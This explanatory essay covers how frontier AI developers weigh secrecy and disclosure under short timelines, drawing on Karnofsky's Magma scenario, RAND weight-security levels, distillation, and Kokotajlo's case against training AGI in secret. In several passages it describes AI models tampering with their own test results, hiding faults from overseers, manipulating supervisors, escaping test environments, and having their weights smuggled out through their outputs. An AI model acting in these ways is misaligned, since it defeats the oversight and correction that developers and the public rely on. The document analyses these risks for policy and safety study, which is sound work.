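# Secrecy, safety disclosure and advocacy by AI developers who expect transformative AI soon

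## The choice facing a developer that expects transformative AI soon

Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Some of their leaders have "short timelines", meaning they expect transformative AI within a few years. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A developer with short timelines has to decide what to keep secret, what to tell rivals, regulators and the public, and what to ask of governments, while unsure how dangerous its own models are and how close anyone else is to building the same thing.

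Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, worked through the problem with an imaginary company called Magma. Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and has since joined the developer Anthropic, called the exercise a nearcast, a strategic analysis that assumes transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year, and nobody else is likely to deploy anything comparable for between six months and two years. Magma can therefore hold its systems back for about that long and work on safety without a less careful company getting there first. This margin is its lead time, the time the nearest rival would need to match its best model. The name Magma comes from an earlier scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme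 AI Risks* uses it too.

Magma trains its models, roughly, by having people approve or disapprove of what the models do across a wide range of tasks. Karnofsky follows Cotra in assuming that this method, without special precautions, would produce AI that tries to overpower humanity. People can reward only what looks good to them, so if a model writes a program that tampers with its own test results and nobody notices, the trainers reward the tampering. If they penalise bad behaviour whenever they notice it, they may teach the model to misbehave only where they cannot see. An AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend is misaligned, and on this account a misaligned model could look much like an aligned one in testing.

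### Action risk and inaction risk

Magma therefore faces both action risk, the risk that its own AI causes a catastrophe, and inaction risk, the risk that someone else's AI causes one because Magma held back. Magma could avoid action risk by stopping, but Karnofsky argues that others would keep building, and that a company willing to deploy powerful AI when Magma will not is probably less careful than Magma.

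A little arithmetic shows how finely balanced the decision can be. Let *a* be the chance that Magma's AI causes a catastrophe if Magma deploys it now, and *b* the chance that someone else's does if Magma waits. Let *c* be the chance that someone else's AI causes one even though Magma has deployed a safe system that helps with defence. Deploying is the less dangerous course when

*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* < *b*.

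Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 30 per cent and *c* is 15 per cent. If *a* is 10 per cent, deploying carries a total risk of 23.5 per cent and is safer than waiting. If *a* is 20 per cent, the total is 32 per cent and Magma should wait. Waiting becomes the safer choice once *a* exceeds about 18 per cent. Good behaviour in testing proves little, so Magma would struggle to tell whether *a* is 10 or 20 per cent, and its staff have a strong incentive to believe the lower figure.

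The three numbers also change while Magma decides what to do. Another six months of safety work should lower *a*, but it also gives rivals time to catch up, which raises *b*. Publishing a safety technique makes other developers' AI less dangerous, but if the technique also makes models more useful, publishing it narrows Magma's lead and leaves less time for its own precautions. Secrecy protects that lead but prevents anyone outside the company from checking its estimate of *a*. Most disputes about what developers should hide or disclose are about the size of these side effects.

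*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022), a shorter essay published that December, compares the problem to a race in which each runner wants to be ahead, anyone who runs too fast may step on a mine, and a single mine is big enough to endanger them all. The essay sorts developers and governments into the cautious, who take misalignment very seriously, and the incautious. It hopes that the cautious will always have enough combined power to stop the incautious from deploying misaligned AI, or to stop that AI from doing catastrophic harm. If the cautious give up AI development altogether, they will probably lose that power. This is a serious argument for a company like Magma to exist, though any AI company would like to believe that it applies to itself.

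The minefield essay also describes two companies that would both love to go slowly, but each races because it fears the other will. If developers are in that position, a deal could let both slow down, provided that it did not break antitrust law. But they may not be, and by July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky firmly rejected the common view that every developer wishes it could slow down but feels forced to race. The difference matters a lot for disclosure. A company that races only out of fear might slow down on learning that its rival is further behind than it thought, or that the dangers are real, while a company that wants to win may treat the same news as a reason to press its advantage.

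### Three phases

To describe what Magma should do, Karnofsky adds a second imaginary body, the International AI Agency (IAIA), whose name echoes that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to an agency backed by a treaty. It tracks projects that might produce transformative AI and acts to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. Its main asset is its informal standing. It employs the best experts, and governments follow its recommendations by default. The story then has three phases, with fuzzy boundaries between them.

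Phase 1 lasts until somebody has AI that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma spends most of its effort on developing such AI. It also tightens security to keep thieves from taking its models and to keep the models from exploiting the same vulnerabilities from the inside. It looks for deals that would ease the pressure to race, such as limited information-sharing agreements or mergers, and companies might take stakes in one another so that each gains if the other does well. It also produces what Karnofsky calls public goods, chiefly evidence about how large the danger is. This could be a demonstration that a model will manipulate its supervisors, or a failure to produce one when experts expected it. The agency monitors every major project, either with the companies' consent or under legal authority. It can give careful companies endorsements that help them recruit, recommend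 penalties for the others, and pass on what each company learns.

Phase 2 begins when Magma has its safe and powerful system but less careful developers may still deploy dangerous ones. Magma can now offer tools as well as warnings. Its AI can find and patch security holes before a misaligned system exploits them, watch for signs that such systems are active, compete with them for money and influence, and help align the next, stronger generation. Magma also keeps making its systems more capable, because its safe systems protect the world only while they are at least as capable as the unsafe ones. The agency can raise its demands as methods improve. For example, it might require any system above a certain level of capability to do as well in alignment tests as one trained with the best known techniques.

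All this may fail if, for instance, an attacker needs far less than a defender, because then no quantity of safe AI makes up for one dangerous system. In that case Karnofsky would have the agency urge governments to suppress dangerous AI development by whatever means it takes, including cyberattacks and the threat of military force. He also allows that Magma might deploy a system with a real chance of causing a catastrophe, if the alternative is to stand by while others deploy something worse. He calls this a last resort and wants a high bar for it, because whoever makes the judgement will be inclined to think the world is better off if they deploy first.

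In phase 3 the risk from misaligned AI is low everywhere, and the main danger comes from people who use obedient AI to seize power. Karnofsky says less about this phase. He aims for a world where safe AI is widely available and existing governments mostly remain in place. He leaves any larger improvement to humanity as a whole.

### What the analysis takes for granted

Karnofsky assumes that Magma and the agency are both good actors, in intent and in action, and that each sees the other that way. He admits that this assumption is rosy. Without it, Magma might distrust the agency and withhold information from it, and the agency might treat Magma as an adversary.

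Karnofsky's central rule for both bodies is selective information sharing, which means choosing the audiences for each piece of information according to whether it mainly helps safety or mainly speeds up capability. A well-meaning company would follow this rule out of prudence, but an ordinary one could use it as a respectable excuse for keeping trade secrets and publishing whatever flatters it. Both companies would make the same statements, so outsiders would find it hard to tell them apart on that basis. They would need a costly signal, an act that supports a claim because someone who did not believe the claim would be unlikely to make the sacrifice. Giving up revenue to delay a release is such a signal, whereas publishing a list of principles is not.

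The rule also calls for Magma to share more with cautious developers than with incautious ones, but Karnofsky leaves open how to tell them apart. Magma must also know that it is ahead and roughly by how much. Karnofsky observed in 2022 that real companies held radically different views about which of them would matter most in the end. A company that overestimates its lead will take more time than the lead allows.

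Soon after Karnofsky's first essays on Magma appeared, two commentators extended the analysis and questioned a further assumption, that the careful company's AI is the one to deploy. Alignment depends partly on luck, such as which line of research a company happens to back. Suppose Magma has a 10 per cent chance of ending up with well-aligned AI and a rival has a 4 per cent chance. When Magma tests its finished system, the results will probably be discouraging, and in more than half of cases its estimate that the system is well aligned might drop below 4 per cent. Magma should then prefer to let the rival try. The commentators concluded that leading developers might do better to agree in advance to deploy whichever developer's system proves best aligned. Such a pact would require far more candour between competitors than Magma's original plan does.

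The same two people estimated Magma's chance of avoiding an AI-caused existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. One said 25 per cent and the other 56. Each also gave a range for where their estimate might settle after a few months of full-time thought. The first gave 10 to 50 per cent and the second 42 to 78. Together the ranges span 10 to 78 per cent, even though the two had read the same essays, accepted the same scenario and written a long commentary together. The first had added up the chances of several routes to success, the largest of which, at 10 per cent, was theoretical insight that nobody has yet foreseen. The second had started from a 10 to 60 per cent chance that AI would do what its developers intend without any special effort. In the arithmetic above, the right decision depended on whether one risk was above or below 18 per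 cent. Estimates this loose cannot settle such a question, so the analysis is more useful as a list of what the decision depends on.

Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects in hindsight. He also noted that the premise, that the world still looks ordinary a year before transformative AI, requires a very sudden change, more sudden than he expected.

### What short timelines change

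Companies in many industries keep secrets that bear on public safety, and the usual remedy is a law that requires them to disclose. Short timelines weaken that remedy. If a legislature needs three years to pass a law and staff an agency to enforce it, the law will come too late for a company that is one year from transformative AI. Until the law is in force, what the public learns depends largely on what the developer chooses to disclose. Short timelines also make early policy work more valuable, because governments can move faster when experts have already debated the details of a policy and some of those experts work in government.

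A lead over competitors also becomes more valuable as transformative AI gets closer. If transformative AI is thirty years away, a leak that shortens a developer's lead by six months hardly matters, because the order of the companies will change many times before then. If it is one year away and the developer is twelve months ahead, the same leak halves the time the developer could have spent on testing.

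Mistakes are harder to put right if transformative AI arrives soon. Nobody can recall a published method or a stolen model on any timeline, but slower progress would give the world years to adapt. Too much secrecy can also do lasting damage. Developers deploy models internally, using them for their own work whether or not they have released them. If a model with a hidden fault helps to build its successor, the fault could carry over before anyone outside the company has heard of either model.

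The public can learn what AI can do from the products it uses when progress is slow, but with fast progress the clearest signs of danger may appear only in a developer's unreleased models. If outsiders don't see those signs for a few months, that delay may be a large part of the time left before transformative AI.

Short timelines may be wrong, in which case a company that acted on them would have spent years hiding information from the public for an emergency that never came, and would have profited from the secrecy. Karnofsky's case for studying the scenario does not require confidence in it. If transformative AI does come soon, there will be very little time to think, so thinking beforehand is worth most in that case. This is a good reason to prepare, but a much weaker reason to withhold information from others.

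By late 2026, the question is practical. Frontier developers use new models internally before releasing them to the public, AI does part of the research that leads to the next models, and some employees worry about what outsiders cannot see in unreleased models. Anyone at these companies who sets a release date or approves a disclosure faces a small version of Magma's choice, without an IAIA to consult.

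### What there is to tell, and whom to tell

A developer has to decide how open to be about each kind of information it holds, because the balance of benefit and harm from disclosure is different for each.

| Information | How sharing it could lower risk | How sharing it could raise risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that training produces | Assessors could examine the model itself | Whoever holds the weights can run the model, and can try to strip out its safeguards |
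| Methods, including algorithmic insight: knowledge of how to train or run models better, which people can carry in their heads | Careful developers could keep up with careless ones | Careless developers could catch up |
| Capability levels, from test scores to pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text before later training | Governments could see what is coming and prepare | Rivals could race harder, and learn which abilities to aim for |
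| Safety findings | Other developers could correct the same fault | Some findings also make models more capable |
| Incidents, such as a model that escapes its test environment | Others could guard against a repeat | Attackers could copy what worked |
| Plans for training, release or a pause | Regulators and the public could hold the company to them | Rivals could time their own moves to win |

Karnofsky would have developers keep secret the weights and any other material that would let a thief deploy a dangerous system, and share working safety techniques widely. Demonstrations of how powerful and dangerous the newest systems are fall in between, because they may inspire competitors as well as alarm regulators.

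Who receives a disclosure matters as much as what it contains. A rival can use a safety finding the same week, along with anything else in the document. An outside assessor can judge whether a company's claims are true. Embedded assessors, who work inside the developer with access to non-public models and records, are especially able to do this, but they depend on the company for that access. Regulators can compel a company to act if the law already gives them the power. Legislators can create that power, but they do so slowly and do much of their work in public. The public can put pressure on all of these groups, but anything a developer tells the public also reaches its rivals.

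The hardest cases involve dual-use information, which helps to make AI both safer and more capable. Karnofsky's nearcast includes many examples. A technique that lets people supervise a model on harder tasks improves safety, but it can also be used to train the model to do those tasks. Publishing proof that a model can break into a secure network would alert people to the danger, but it would also advertise the model's abilities. Karnofsky recommended deciding case by case, with the option of telling only a few trusted developers. He also wanted companies to start practising at once, with an internal process for deciding what to publish instead of a fixed rule to publish everything or nothing. He expected the early attempts to be clumsy and to include mistakes.

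## Keeping model weights and training methods secret

A leading AI developer has ordinary commercial reasons to keep its best model's weights and training methods from rivals. The safety argument for secrecy depends on who might steal them. In *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* (2023), Karnofsky feared that incautious developers could steal a cautious company's model and rush to deploy it for their own gain. They could also remove the model's safeguards, many of which, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, are in the weights themselves.

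### What a leak does to a lead

Suppose a developer is eight months ahead of its nearest rival and plans to spend five of those months testing its new model and fixing the problems it finds. If a leak cuts the lead to four months, the rival will have a comparable model a month before the safety work is done. The developer can drop the last month of work, which raises the risk from its own model, or finish the work and let the rival go first, which may raise the risk from the rival's model.

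Only the fourth month of lost lead does this damage, because the first three use up slack. If the lead is *L* months, the safety work takes *s* months and the leak shortens the lead by *k* months, the plan still works if *k* is at most *L* − *s*. The date of the leak doesn't change the shortfall. If the leak happens two months into the work, the developer has six months of lead left and loses four of them, which leaves two months for three months' work.

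Detecting a theft is valuable even when preventing it has failed, because a developer that knows at once can do the most important tests first or warn a government. If the leak happens on the first day and nobody detects it, the developer will keep to its old schedule and learn of it only when the rival's model appears in month four.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar example in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), in which making an AI controllable takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished. If several developers are close together, a team that stops to do this work loses the lead to a less careful one. A lead also lets a developer use safety measures that make a model worse. If the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe version, only a developer with a large lead can use it without being overtaken.

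All this assumes that the developer will use its lead for safety, which good security does not ensure. In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, Clymer advises Magma to build more capable models at close to full speed at first, slowing down for safety by no more than about 5 per cent. Clymer considers a larger slowdown worthwhile only after AI has greatly accelerated Magma's own research. Until then, secrecy protects a lead that Magma intends to use for safety later, and everyone else has to trust that it will.

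### How weights and insights get out

Clymer notes that an attacker cannot get model weights by asking an employee, because no one can memorize that many numbers. A company can keep the weights on a few servers and monitor what leaves them. For example, if the weights take up one terabyte and the servers can send out only ten gigabytes a day, a thief would need a hundred days to copy them and would have to go unnoticed throughout. Clymer considers hardware that enforces such a limit promising but speculative.

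A model that serves customers has to send them answers, and a thief inside the system could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a check on the model's output that is meant to lengthen such a theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

Algorithmic insights are harder to confine, because people have to know them in order to use them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists 44 routes by which attackers could obtain them. The study drew on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts, who worried most about people. Staff accidentally reveal things at conferences and parties, former employees take what they know to their next job, and spies can apply for positions. The experts thought even amateurs could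 use several of the routes, including former employees, because these depend mainly on the company's own mistakes. They also saw little connection between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. For example, the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is short enough for someone to learn it by overhearing a phone call.

The usual defence is to divide up the knowledge so that few people have all of it. This slows research, since researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Insights also lose value over time. If another developer will discover the same method in three months, keeping it secret gains at most three months.

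Rivals can also learn from a model without breaking into its developer's systems. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based companies of doing this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Townsend (2026) explained in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that such campaigns try to capture a model's reasoning as well as its answers.

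Developers can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning, but that protection can fail. In October, the security company Xint described a flaw in how OpenAI's models condense long conversations. The flaw had let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make a rival cheaper to train, Townsend reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026). Keeping the weights secret does not prevent distillation, because anyone who buys access to a model also gets outputs that can be used to train an imitation.

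### Which secret is worth more

A thief who steals a model's weights has a working model at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless consider some insights about training strategically more valuable than any single model, because a thief can apply them to one model after another. The thief does need enough chips, data and engineers to do so.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much a rival would gain by stealing all of a developer's insights. Better algorithms have roughly tripled the effect of a given amount of computing power each year, while the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. A rival that is eight months behind on both and steals every algorithm but no chips would recover a little over three of the eight months. In the earlier example, that would use up the developer's slack and not much more. These growth rates are averages,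 however, and one exceptional insight could help a rival far more.

Clymer thinks the weights will matter more once AI can do AI research, because whoever steals such a model can use it to produce new research insights on demand. A thief who takes only the insights is limited to those the developer has already produced, and the developer can still decide how fast to produce more. Once the weights are stolen, the developer can do little to stop a reckless thief from building a more powerful model.

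The two views conflict less than they seem to, because RAND considers a model that its owner only uses, while Clymer considers one that does its owner's research. As AI takes over more of the research at frontier developers, Clymer's case becomes more relevant. Even then, a thief with few chips could run only a few copies of the stolen model, so stolen weights are most dangerous when the rival who obtains them already has large data centres.

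### From open publication to closed

The idea that true information can be dangerous is much older than AI, but *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) supplied the terms for discussing it. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. So can a general idea, because a capable developer may be able to work out the details. Model weights are specific data, while most algorithmic insights are general ideas. Drawing attention to information that is already public can also do harm by pointing adversaries to it. Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the hidden information is valuable.

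The same paper makes an argument that is awkward for any developer hoping to stay ahead through secrecy. Leaks may speed up as a lead grows. A country might find that it cannot keep a weapon secret once it is more than about one generation ahead of its enemy's. If so, inventing faster would bring both sides more destructive weapons sooner without lengthening the country's lead. The leader should then advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable margin. This is hard to reconcile with Clymer's advice to move at nearly full speed. If no AI developer can stay more than eight months ahead, however hard it works, each advance by the leader also moves its rivals forward.

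By 2015 AI researchers were publishing most of their work, and OpenAI made openness part of its name. Elon Musk, one of its founders, argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described a community divided over which parts of AI research should be open, in which many people feared leaving such power to a few people.

In a 2017 paper, Bostrom accepted that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI, and judged that openness about basic research would probably do good in the short and medium term. His objection concerned the period just before very advanced AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, he argued, they differ only in their chips and data, so more of them will be near the front and at least one will probably be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.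 He still favoured openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals, and wanted outsiders to be able to supervise its plans.

Three organisations made their own versions of this argument into policy:

- **OpenAI** announced itself in December 2015 with a promise to encourage its researchers strongly to publish. Its charter of April 2018 predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. By March 2023 its technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, design and training method, and gave competition as a reason alongside safety. It now keeps the weights and training methods of its leading models to itself, though in August 2025 it released the weights of two smaller models.
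- **Anthropic** stated in March 2023 that it generally did not publish research that makes AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It still publishes a good deal of safety research and sells access to its Claude models without releasing their weights.
- **The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)**, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, went furthest. In November 2018 it made its new research secret by default and published a result only after a specific decision to do so. That research disappointed its leaders, and since 2024 MIRI has concentrated on public communication and policy, where it argues openly for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

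Secrecy at OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence of motive, because both companies have products to protect. It does make recruiting somewhat harder for them, because, as Bostrom observed, talented researchers like employers who let them build a reputation by publishing. MIRI had no product and gave up academic credit, so its secrecy is better evidence of sincerity. Outsiders cannot tell whether MIRI's secrecy prevented any harm.

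The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued against secrecy in a 1989 essay, which *Thoughts on the Weapon of Openness* examines. He claimed that a side that keeps secrets in a contest over technology loses more than it gains in the long run, so open societies tend to outperform closed ones. That may be true over decades, but a developer with an eight-month lead and short timelines cannot wait that long. Kantrowitz also defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". A legislator deciding whether to regulate a model needs to know what it can do and how it has behaved, but does not need its weights. A company can therefore keep its weights secret and still be open in Kantrowitz's sense.

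### How well developers protect their secrets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024), provides the usual scale for measuring how well a company protects its model weights. The scale has five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the strongest kind of attack that a company at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Rough size of such an attack |
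|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider needs far less |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
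| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic had described its own security as not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It said that sophisticated insiders, and state attackers with previously unknown software flaws, were outside the scope of its current safeguards, and that no frontier developer met the necessary standard. The dispute is therefore about whether Anthropic has reached SL3, and nobody involved claims it has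 reached SL4.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Thefts could still have occurred, because a competent spy agency would try to leave no trace and a company might not announce a theft it detected. The report also found that security varied across the industry and that some developers had made no public commitments about it.

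The publicly known intrusions mostly threatened secrets other than model weights. In September 2026 CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Claude. Rao noted in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) that they did so as part of a bug-hunting program, so the break-in was a warning rather than a theft. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, lists a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room among the cases that have drawn Silicon Valley's attention to state espionage. Such a device can't copy weights, but it could pick up algorithmic insights and plans.

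Companies have responded by watching their own people more closely. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and screened off parts of its offices, and at Meta even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to enter the building housing its most advanced AI work, according to Constantin. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to monitor risks from insiders. Before its stock market listing, it warned investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to do so.

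Higher security levels would change daily life at these companies much more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list travel restrictions, on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work as ways to protect insights at the fifth level. Some experts wanted such measures and others disliked the cost, but they generally did not dispute either the need or the cost. A first *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) now exists, but secure buildings and trustworthy hardware suppliers take years to arrange, so a developer with short timelines may have transformative AI before it can store it securely.

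Commercial pressure is unlikely to close the gap. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not be enough, even though companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property. A company weighs the cost of security against its own losses from a theft, but much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

Security below SL5 can still be useful, even if the best-known developers are only at about SL3 and a state that made stealing their secrets a top priority would probably succeed. Clymer points out that the situation is worse if terrorist groups can steal the weights as well, or if states can steal them sooner. In the eight-month example, a defence that only delayed the theft until after month five would save all the safety work. Theft by one government would also add just one developer to worry about, whereas publishing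 the model would add a great many.

The objection does show that a developer may not have the same lead over every rival. A company at SL3 may be eight months ahead of an ordinary competitor, but it should not assume any such lead over a state willing to spend $1 billion on stealing its model. The company also bears responsibility for the risk of theft, so if it trains a dangerous model that it cannot protect, it should count what a thief might do with that model among the risks of training it.

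### Whether better security encourages racing

A second objection is that better security could intensify the race to build powerful AI. *Hot Take: Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would be unprofitable and few would invest. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AI that matches people at most tasks could dominate everyone else, so all of them would have a huge incentive to get there first. Better security moves the world towards the second extreme.

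The post's author noticed a problem with this reasoning. OpenAI had raised $40 billion in its latest funding round even though several governments could probably steal its models. Investors may expect a company to earn plenty from its customers even if a foreign government has a copy of the model. If so, fear of theft is deterring little investment now, and better security would attract little more.

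Theft can encourage racing too. Stolen weights could erase years of advantage and make the race worse, according to *AI Security Priorities*, and Bostrom argued that developers who are neck and neck cannot risk pausing. Security therefore makes it easier for the leader to slow down, but it also raises the value of winning. Which effect is larger depends on how those behind respond. A company that is a year behind and cannot steal may give up or look for a merger, but a government that expects the winner to hold lasting power over it is more likely to spend more or to attack. The objection is therefore most serious for rivalry between states at SL5, a level of security far above what OpenAI or Anthropic has now. One strategy on Clymer's list that could help there is for the leader to share the benefits of its AI, perhaps as part of a non-proliferation agreement, so that the others have less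 to lose by coming second.

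## Keeping the newest models and their abilities hidden

A developer can keep a model's weights and training methods secret while disclosing that the model exists and what it can do. Keeping the weights and methods secret mainly hinders rivals who want to copy the model, but hiding its existence and abilities also hinders everyone who might need to respond to it, such as safety researchers, legislators and companies whose software it could break into.

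A company can end up in this second kind of secrecy without deciding to. Outsiders are unlikely to learn of a new model before its release unless somebody tells them, because a data centre running a company's own AI agents looks much like one serving its customers.

### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against this secrecy in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it, and he expected them to hide AGI for longer because their leaders would fear a public backlash, rivals racing harder and a government shutdown. Meanwhile, they would use the AGI to automate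 their research and build a stronger system. He expected this to take fewer people than earlier secret projects in the industry, so fewer could leak it.

The first danger Kokotajlo describes is loss of control. Only a few dozen people would be checking whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and a few executive branch officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. Developers can notice and fix most faults in an AI, but some faults would lead the AI to hide them. Once AI is more capable than its overseers and has wide permissions, a single fault of that kind could be catastrophic, and Kokotajlo expects hurried, largely automated development to produce several. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believe is aligned. This is more a judgement than a calculation, since the probabilities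 in his footnote add up to 95 per cent and refer to two categories he never defines.

Adding overseers helps far more if they can examine the model itself. Suppose each of thirty insiders has an independent 1 per cent chance of spotting a hidden fault. The chance that at least one of them spots it is 26 per cent, and for three hundred people with the same chance it is 95 per cent. But if the company gives outsiders only a written summary, each might have a tenth of an insider's chance, and three hundred outsiders would then do no better than the thirty insiders.

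The second danger remains even if the AI is perfectly obedient, because it would then obey a handful of people. They could use it to take over the US government. Kokotajlo also describes a more ordinary temptation, in which leaders who had made reckless decisions might fear ending up on trial and ask their AI how to avoid it. He used to think the best protection was for good people to get to AGI first, but he now expects the situation to be chaotic enough to tempt them as well.

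He also explains why even ill-intentioned leaders would tell the President. If a whistleblower surprised the White House, it might shut the project down, but a President who was already in on the secret would see the whistleblower as a traitor. One commenter on a forum copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* replied that telling the President only moves power from one small group to another, and that nobody has a reliable way to let humanity decide. That is a good reply to the view that disclosure will spread power evenly, but early disclosure can still give courts, legislators and other companies a chance to object while the developer needs their cooperation.

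Kokotajlo compares this secrecy to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared Congress would cut their funding. They failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, and Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. Some of the project's physicists also worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, and they did calculations before concluding that it was safe. Kokotajlo expects people inside an AGI project to have arguments with similar stakes, but to rely less on calculation and more on speculation.

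One wartime project is weak evidence about AI companies, which have customers and investors to talk to. But the security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic support the same conclusion. If a leading state can probably steal a company's weights, it can surely find out that a new model exists. Secrecy would then mostly hide the model from the public and legislature of the company's own country.

### What rivals learn from an announcement

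Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. By 2025 he believed that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would learn of the milestones regardless of what the American public was told.

The most serious reply is that disclosure could help other American companies and developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They probably spy on the leader less than a state would, so they have more to learn from a disclosure. Test scores and employees' accounts of how they use a model could help them find research that works and raise money. If the leader also gave thousands of outsiders access, some of those outsiders could distil the model by training their own on its outputs. Another commenter doubted that disclosure would reveal much, arguing that everyone already knows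 to aim for longer tasks, better memory and fewer invented facts.

How much this matters depends on what the company discloses. The developer in the earlier example could lose three months of its lead and still finish its safety work. It would still have enough time if it announced a test score that brought its rival one month closer, but not if it granted access that brought the rival four months closer. Nobody has measured how much either kind of disclosure shortens a lead. It also matters whether the leader would spend the extra time on safety. If Magma follows Clymer's advice to move at close to full speed at first, losing a month of its lead at that stage takes little time away from safety work.

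Kokotajlo proposed a compromise in which the public would know what the newest systems can do and outside scientists would study them, but terrorists would not get the weights. Chief executives would promise not to train AGI in secret. Once their models reached a set score, companies would publish their best internal results. They would give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to every model in internal use. They would also publish a safety case, a written argument for why they think they are not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it on social media without approval. He thought this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem, though he was not confident in the particular policies.

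### What AI researchers expected

Many researchers close to the subject expected companies to keep models that could meaningfully speed up AI research internal. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them from August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release such models, ten expected them to stay internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company.

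The study gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the broader claim that companies or governments would increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use.

The most common reason given for keeping models internal, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing them would help competitors. Participants in ten interviews mentioned the shortage of computing power. One former frontier-company researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, so selling it to customers would be a waste. As a reason to release models, participants in ten interviews mentioned the pressure to earn revenue and satisfy investors. A startup founder said these companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year". Some participants expected companies to keep the best model and sell a weaker one trained from it.

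These figures can't serve as a forecast. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. Ten of the 25 came through professional contacts or recommendations, and seven had written papers on closely related topics, so the sample probably overrepresents people who take the scenario seriously. Field coded the interviews alone and used Claude, a model made by one of the companies in question, to sort the answers behind the ten-to-four split. Participants generally took "internal" to mean withheld from the public but not necessarily from the government.

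### Claude Mythos Preview

The following spring, Anthropic took a course between the two predictions. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and work out how to exploit them, mostly without human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and said it did not plan to make it generally available.

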